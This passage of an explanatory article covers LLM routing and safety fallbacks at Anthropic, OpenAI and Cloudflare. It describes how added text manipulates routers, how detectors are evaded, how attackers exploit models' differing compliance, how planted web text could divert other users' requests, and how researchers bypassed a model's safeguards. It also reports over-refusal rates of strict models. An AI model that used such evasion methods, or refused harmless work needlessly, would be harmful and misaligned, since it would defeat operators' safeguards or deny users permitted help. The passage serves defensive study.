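A detector can screen requests before the router reads them. Shafran and colleagues tried a filter for unnatural text, which in one test caught 97% of the altered requests and wrongly flagged 3% of the ordinary ones. When they made the added text look more natural, the same filter caught none of the altered requests, and the new attacks still moved 51% to 100% of the weak model's requests.

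Zhang and colleagues built a detector that compares each request with four ordinary ones and takes a majority vote. It caught nearly all attacks of the three types it was trained on and took only 9 milliseconds per request. They report an average false-positive rate below 2.5% in one part of their paper and below 4% in another. None of the attacks succeeded when attackers could see only the detector's scores, but 26% to 32% did when attackers could see its inner workings.

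Even a low false-positive rate affects many honest users if attacks are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 daily requests are attacks. A detector that catches all 10 and has a false-positive rate of 2.5% will also flag about 250 honest requests.

The designer must also decide what to do with requests the detector flags. Sending them to the strong model gives a free upgrade to customers who were trying to get one. Sending them to the weak model helps people who want weaker safeguards, since they can trigger the detector on purpose. Refusing them helps neither group, but it lets anyone who can alter another user's requests get those requests refused.

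Zhang and colleagues also had the four routers vote on each request, and 99% to 100% of the attacks still succeeded. Text that worked against one router usually worked against the others, much as language models tend to make the same errors.

### Random routing and limits on switching

An attacker cannot manipulate a router that chooses at random, but such a router also ignores which model can be trusted with the request. A compromise is to choose at random among only the models whose trusted regions include the request. This limits harms that build up over many requests, such as costs, because the attacker gets the expensive model no more often than anyone else. It does little against an attacker who needs only one harmful answer. If half of all requests go to the weaker model, someone who tries five times has a 97% chance of reaching it at least once.

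Shafran and colleagues discuss limiting how often each user's requests can go to the strong model. If 60% of a customer's questions are hard, a 30% cap would leave half of those to the weak model. The system also has no data on new users at first, and an attacker can keep opening new accounts.

Another kind of limit allows the text of a request to move it only to a model with stronger safeguards. The operator picks the starting model using facts that the user can't rewrite, such as the type of account. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* similarly warns against letting a router that reads untrusted text relax its own rules. But attacks that run up costs remain as easy as before.

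### Training the router to resist small changes

Montreuil and colleagues train the router itself to resist manipulation. For each expert, they add a penalty to the usual surrogate loss $\Phi(x)$:

$$\Phi(x) + \nu \max_{\|x' - x\| \le \gamma} \bigl\|\Delta(x') - \Delta(x)\bigr\|.$$

Here $\Delta(x)$ lists the differences between that expert's score and each other expert's score, $x'$ is any altered input within a distance $\gamma$ of the original, and $\nu$ sets the weight of the penalty. The loss is therefore high if a small change to the input can change the scores a lot.

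They tested the method on small pictures in 100 classes, with three simulated experts, one of them weak. The table gives the accuracy of the whole system.

| Condition | Standard training | Robust training |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 72.8% | 67.0% |
| Attack towards any wrong expert | 17.2% | 49.8% |
| Attack towards the weak expert | 13.4% | 64.8% |

Robust training lowers accuracy by 5.8 points when there is no attack and raises it by 32.6 points under the general attack. It therefore raises average accuracy only if attackers alter more than about 15% of the inputs. The loss without an attack was only half a point for finding objects in photographs, measured on that task's own accuracy scale, and there was no loss for predicting house prices.

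The theoretical guarantee is a form of consistency, so it doesn't bound the error rate. It assumes that alterations stay within the distance $\gamma$, which is reasonable for slight pixel changes but not for a sentence added to a request. It also assumes that the router's family of functions is flexible enough to keep the experts' scores apart throughout that range, and that the alterations don't affect the experts' own answers. A person may well not notice a few changed pixels, but a model given the same altered input can be fooled along with the router.

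### One safety floor for every destination

The most direct protection against attacks on safety is to leave no weakly protected model in the system, so that every destination, including the fallback, meets the same limit on harmful answers. If Mixtral's rate in the formula above were also 10.4%, $w$ would cancel out, and the system's rate would be 10.4% wherever the requests went. Attacks on costs and quality would still work, because they exploit the differences that make routing useful: the strong model costs more, and the weak one makes more mistakes.

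As Bhatti and Vaddina argue, a floor has to apply to each model together with its defences. In their data on agents that encounter hidden malicious instructions, the strongest defence cut GPT-4o's rate of harmful actions from 47.7% to 6.8%. They also simulated systems that switch to a fallback when a model detects such an attack. Making detection less likely raised the harm with some fallbacks and lowered it with others, so switching to a fallback without a floor can be worse than not switching.

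A strict floor can make a system less useful. Bhatti and Vaddina compared 44 models, and the one with the fewest harmful answers refused harmless requests at 1.62 times the median rate.

Limiting each model's average rate of compliance with harmful requests is also not enough. Suppose ten models each comply with 1% of harmful requests, but each with a different 1%. An attacker who can pick the model for every request could get up to 10% of harmful requests answered. The designer therefore also needs to measure how many harmful requests at least one destination would answer.

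## Routers that AI companies run today

Most of the systems described so far send a request to a stronger model when a weaker one might get it wrong. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also does the reverse. It moves requests on certain subjects from its most capable public models to weaker ones, because a better answer on those subjects could do more harm. OpenAI has routed requests by difficulty, by signs that the user is in distress and by the risk of misuse. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure for other businesses, offers a router meant to reduce its customers' AI bills.

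### Anthropic's fallback to weaker models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It has the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but much stronger safeguards. Only a small group of trusted organisations could use Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Fable 5 can outperform experts on some very complex biological tasks and could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. Smaller AI systems called classifiers therefore check for restricted requests and harmful outputs. When a classifier detects restricted biology, the system sends the request to a less capable model, which was Opus 4.8 at launch and Opus 5 by August.

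A model's trusted region here depends on how much harm its answers could do, not on how often they are wrong, so its boundary moves as models improve. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, Opus 5 has no biology fallback because it is less capable than Fable 5 at long research tasks. Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, does have one. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, reports that Opus 5.5 outperformed a flagship model that was only a few weeks old.

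| Subject | Requests that Opus 5.5 may not answer | What happens instead |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Writing attack code, searching compiled programs for weaknesses, testing a system by breaking in | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Biology | Virology, toxicology or molecular design that could serve medicine or weapons | Opus 5 answers |
| AI development | A few specialised tasks, such as low-level code for certain AI chips | Opus 5 answers |
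| Copying the model | Asking it to write out its internal reasoning word for word | No model answers |

Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards and may also block the request. Organisations doing legitimate biology or defensive security work can apply for access with fewer restrictions, and Anthropic also considers signals of whether an account is trustworthy.

### The safety margin

A classifier can let a harmful request through or divert a harmless one. Anthropic deliberately diverts more harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones get through. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes setting classifiers to block requests that the company knows are probably harmless. Anthropic calls these requests the safety margin, and made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin also limits the damage from attacks, because someone who gets slightly past the classifier usually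 gets answers only to these low-risk requests.

At launch, the biology classifier blocked almost the whole subject. Anthropic chose this because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. The company then rewrote the rules that define restricted content, consulted experts, produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. The 7 August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Fable 5 can now explain lab results and symptoms, but Opus 5 still handles the dual-use requests that professional research and drug development depend on.

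The cut in fallbacks suggests how wide the original margin was. If the new classifier catches everything it should, Anthropic now considers at least 85 of every 100 requests that the old one diverted safe for Fable 5. But fallbacks would also drop if the new classifier missed more harmful requests. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but gives no rate.

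On 12 June, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls at the end of the month. Anthropic found that many weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, but it still trained a new cybersecurity classifier. The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

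### How one flag affects a whole conversation

The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of the user, so text that the user never typed can trigger a fallback, as Anthropic acknowledges. In principle, someone could plant alarming text on a web page to push other people's work to a weaker model.

After a fallback, the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. The classifier may then trigger again because the flagged text is still in the conversation, so Anthropic suggests editing the message before switching back.

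This makes a low false-positive rate matter more in long conversations. Suppose each turn of a harmless conversation has an independent 0.5% chance of triggering a fallback, and the user never switches back. The chance of at least one fallback in 50 turns is 22%. The weaker model answers turn $t$ if any turn up to then triggered a fallback, so its average share of the turns is

$$1 - \frac{1}{50}\sum_{t=1}^{50} 0.995^t \approx 12\%.$$

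If each fallback affected only one turn, the share would be 0.5%.

Anthropic's own apps notify the user of the switch and show a label with the model that answered. Users can turn off automatic switching, in which case the conversation pauses instead.

When a classifier blocks a request made through Anthropic's programming interface (API), the developer gets a refusal unless they have set up a fallback to a weaker model. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) warn in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that developers must set this up for every call, including those from retry buttons and secondary agents. If the classifier interrupts an answer partway, the weaker model can continue from the unfinished text. Later turns go directly to the weaker model without a marker in the response, so developers have to check the usage record to be sure which model answered. If several agents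 share a session, only the blocked agent changes models.

### OpenAI's routers

OpenAI has introduced several routers since August 2025 and has since withdrawn or changed some of them.

| System | Introduced | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|
| Choice between a fast model and a reasoning model | August 2025 | Ended for free and Go users in December 2025, unclear for other plans |
| Routing of users in distress | September 2025 | In use in October 2025, unclear since |
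| Automatic switch to a weaker model for suspicious cyber requests in Codex | Early 2026 | In use in April 2026, unclear since |
| Extra checks on cyber and biology requests, with an optional switch | With GPT-5.6 in 2026 | Running in ChatGPT, Codex and the API |

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router that chose between a fast model and a slower one that reasons before answering. It chose based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training it on records of when users switched models themselves, which responses they preferred and which answers were correct. Only the records of correctness measure errors directly. Users who reached their usage limit got a smaller version of each model, whatever they were asking. OpenAI planned to combine everything into a single model later.

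In December 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically choosing a model for users on its free and low-priced Go plans. They got the fast model, GPT-5.2 Instant, unless they selected reasoning themselves. OpenAI's stated reason, in a release note quoted in Croma's *ChatGPT Free and Go tiers now use the fastest models by default*, was "to maximise choice". Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* attributes the change to money. According to *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025), the router had raised free users' use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% in four months, but had hurt daily user numbers because people preferred quick answers to better ones.

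Subscribers to the more expensive Plus and Pro plans kept the router at that point. In May 2026, Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 Instant was becoming ChatGPT's default model. Paying users may still have a router, since a default model can coexist with one.

### Disputes over unannounced switching

On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that ChatGPT would soon send some conversations showing acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. OpenAI chose reasoning models because they follow safety guidelines more consistently and are harder to manipulate.

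The GPT-5 system card supports the second point. When testers used known tricks to request forbidden content, GPT-5's reasoning model gave unsafe answers to 0.1% to 0.5% of prompts, depending on the category. The rates were 1.9% to 6.3% for the older GPT-4o and 2.2% to 6.6% for GPT-5's fast model. However, these tests don't measure how well a model responds to someone in distress.

When OpenAI began testing the router later that month, people who had chosen GPT-4o objected. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied that the router worked message by message and switched models only temporarily (quoted in Willison, 2025). He added that ChatGPT would name the active model "when asked", which let users check if they suspected a switch but didn't alert those who hadn't noticed one.

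By October, OpenAI had switched to sending distressed users to GPT-5 Instant, which answers faster, if they had selected a non-reasoning model or automatic model selection. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) says mental health experts guided the changes, but gives no figures comparing GPT-5 Instant with the earlier destination. It also describes a planned system that estimates whether a user is under 18. As another safety margin, users whose age is uncertain will get the more protected version of ChatGPT, so some adults will get it too.

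A similar dispute followed in 2026 over Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that its new model, GPT-5.3-Codex, was highly capable in cybersecurity, but treated it as if it were because it couldn't rule this out. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that such a model is difficult to monitor because a request like "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from someone repairing a program or planning to attack it. The company warned that its classifiers might affect legitimate work, and offered verified users better access.

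Codex sent suspicious requests to GPT-5.2, which is less capable in cybersecurity. In the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, one user complained that false alarms were locking people out of the new model, and quoted OpenAI's plan to start notifying users about the rerouting. So at least some requests had been rerouted without notice. By April, users did see a notice, according to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026).

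With GPT-5.6, OpenAI introduced a different procedure, in which a suspicious request triggers an additional automated check that can delay or block the answer. While the user waits, OpenAI may offer a retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a less capable model that doesn't need the check. OpenAI promises that it "will not silently switch models through this control", although this leaves open whether it might do so through other controls. Someone who makes many suspicious requests can temporarily face the check on every request, even those unrelated to biology or security. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* now lists ChatGPT, Codex and the API as covered.

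According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, suspicious activity on its most capable cyber models in the API, including GPT-6 Cyber, leads to an error message or a temporary loss of access. OpenAI doesn't describe rerouting these requests to a weaker model. An error is less convenient than a weaker model's answer, but customers can't mistake it for an answer from the model they asked for.

### Cloudflare's Auto Router

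Cloudflare released a pre-call router at the end of September 2026. Cloudflare's *Cut your AI spend with AI Gateway's Auto Router* (2026) describes a classifier that rates a request's complexity and then balances the expected quality of the answer against its cost. InfoQ reports that the classifier also scores ambiguity, stakes and dependence on earlier context. In Cloudflare's own benchmark, the router's success rate was ten points below that of Claude Opus 5.5, at a third of the cost.

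Whether that is a good trade depends on the cost of a failure. If Opus 5.5 costs $C$ per task, the router saves $\tfrac{2}{3}C$ per task and causes one extra failure in every ten tasks. It therefore pays off only if a failure costs less than

$$\frac{\tfrac{2}{3}C}{0.1} \approx 6.7\,C.$$

If a task costs 30 cents with Opus 5.5, the limit is $2. A failed draft of an internal email may well cost less than that, but a wrong answer to an important customer probably costs more. Taking stakes into account could help if the extra failures fall mostly on unimportant tasks, but an average success rate can't show whether they do.

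A customer's own requests may also differ from the benchmark. Microsoft's *Model router in Foundry Models*, published in November 2026 for a competing product, encourages customers to evaluate cost and quality on their own workload. For both products, "trusted" means that quality is good enough for the price, not that errors stay within a limit.

### Benchmark scores that mix two models

When a router can replace the model being tested, a benchmark score no longer measures that model alone. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes this problem in the first independent tests of Fable 5, before the model was suspended in June. Opus 4.8 answered the flagged questions in Anthropic's own apps, while testers using the API had to choose between sending those questions to Opus 4.8 and counting the refusals as failures.

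The testing company Vals AI published both scores. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 came second with 93.18% when it used the fallback, and 94th with 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. If the answers were otherwise the same, the 37.6-point difference is the share of questions that the classifiers blocked and Opus 4.8 then got right. Fable 5 therefore answered at most 62.4% of the questions itself, and it got at least $55.56 / 62.4 = 89\%$ of those right. The lower score is mostly due to blocked questions rather than gaps in Fable 5's knowledge of science.

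Average scores can hide the problem. Vals AI's overall index changed only from 75.14% to 74.92%, even though Fable 5 refused nearly all the biology and cybersecurity questions. Artificial Analysis, another tester, included the fallback answers in its scores. Fable 5 came first on its main index, with Opus 4.8 answering in its place on about 8% of tasks. On one test, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%.

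*Agents' Last Exam*, a benchmark of long tasks, reports a pass rate of 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 took over. The classifiers had picked out different tasks, mostly in science, so the switch may not have caused the lower rate. GPT-5.5 provides a more informative comparison because it was tested on the same tasks. It was one point ahead of Fable 5 on the tasks without a switch and two points ahead on all tasks combined.

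Both ways of scoring are valid. A biologist choosing a model needs the score with the fallback, since that is the service they will get, while a developer who hasn't set up a fallback needs the score that counts refusals as failures. Someone studying the model's abilities needs to compare it with other models on only the questions it answered itself. All of these scores can change whenever Anthropic adjusts the classifiers, so Fable 5's biology results from June became outdated in August. Testers also have to check for switches to the fallback, because Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded them in a separate log rather than in the answers. Bricken and colleagues warn developers that statistics filed under the requested model will be wrong whenever a fallback has answered.

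### What companies publish about errors

Anthropic seems to measure false positives for each subject but publishes only a ranking. In June, it didn't charge for requests blocked before any output. By September, it charged for them in biology, AI development and attempts to copy the model, partly to disrupt coordinated attacks. Its help page says false-positive rates are lowest in these categories, which implies a higher rate in cybersecurity. The page gives no numbers, so a customer can't tell whether "lowest" means blocking one harmless request in a thousand or one in ten thousand.

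OpenAI expects its API cyber safeguards to affect "only a small portion of traffic" and says it is still calibrating them. The GPT-5 system card gives error rates for the individual models that the router chooses between. On short factual questions without web access, for example, the fast model answered 47% incorrectly and the reasoning model 40%. The router's own error rate also depends on which questions it sends to each model.

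The certificates described earlier include an error limit, a confidence level and the number of examples they are based on, but none of the companies' figures above comes with all three. To support "over 99%" with 95% confidence, Anthropic would need at least 299 attempts, all blocked, and its announcement doesn't give the number of attempts. Even a certified figure would apply only to the technique tested, and attackers can look for another.

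False positives are easier to certify, since ordinary users don't choose their requests to fool the classifier. Suppose a company has experts review 400 randomly chosen fallbacks, and they judge 300 to be harmless. Then, with 95% confidence, between about 70% and 79% of all fallbacks are harmless. If fallbacks make up 0.5% of traffic, about 0.35% to 0.4% of all requests are harmless but went to the weaker model. The company could publish this estimate without revealing how its classifier works, and repeat the review after each update.

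The same method hardly works for harmful requests that get through, because they are rare. If one accepted request in 100,000 is harmful, a random sample of 3,000 has a 3% chance of containing one. Companies therefore rely on specialists who try to break the safeguards. According to Anthropic, researchers at a US government testing centre agreed that Fable 5's cyber safeguards were "extraordinarily strong", and by the end of June nobody had found a technique that unlocked a whole class of harmful behaviour. This is good evidence that the safeguards are hard to break, but it can't be used to estimate the rate of harmful answers.
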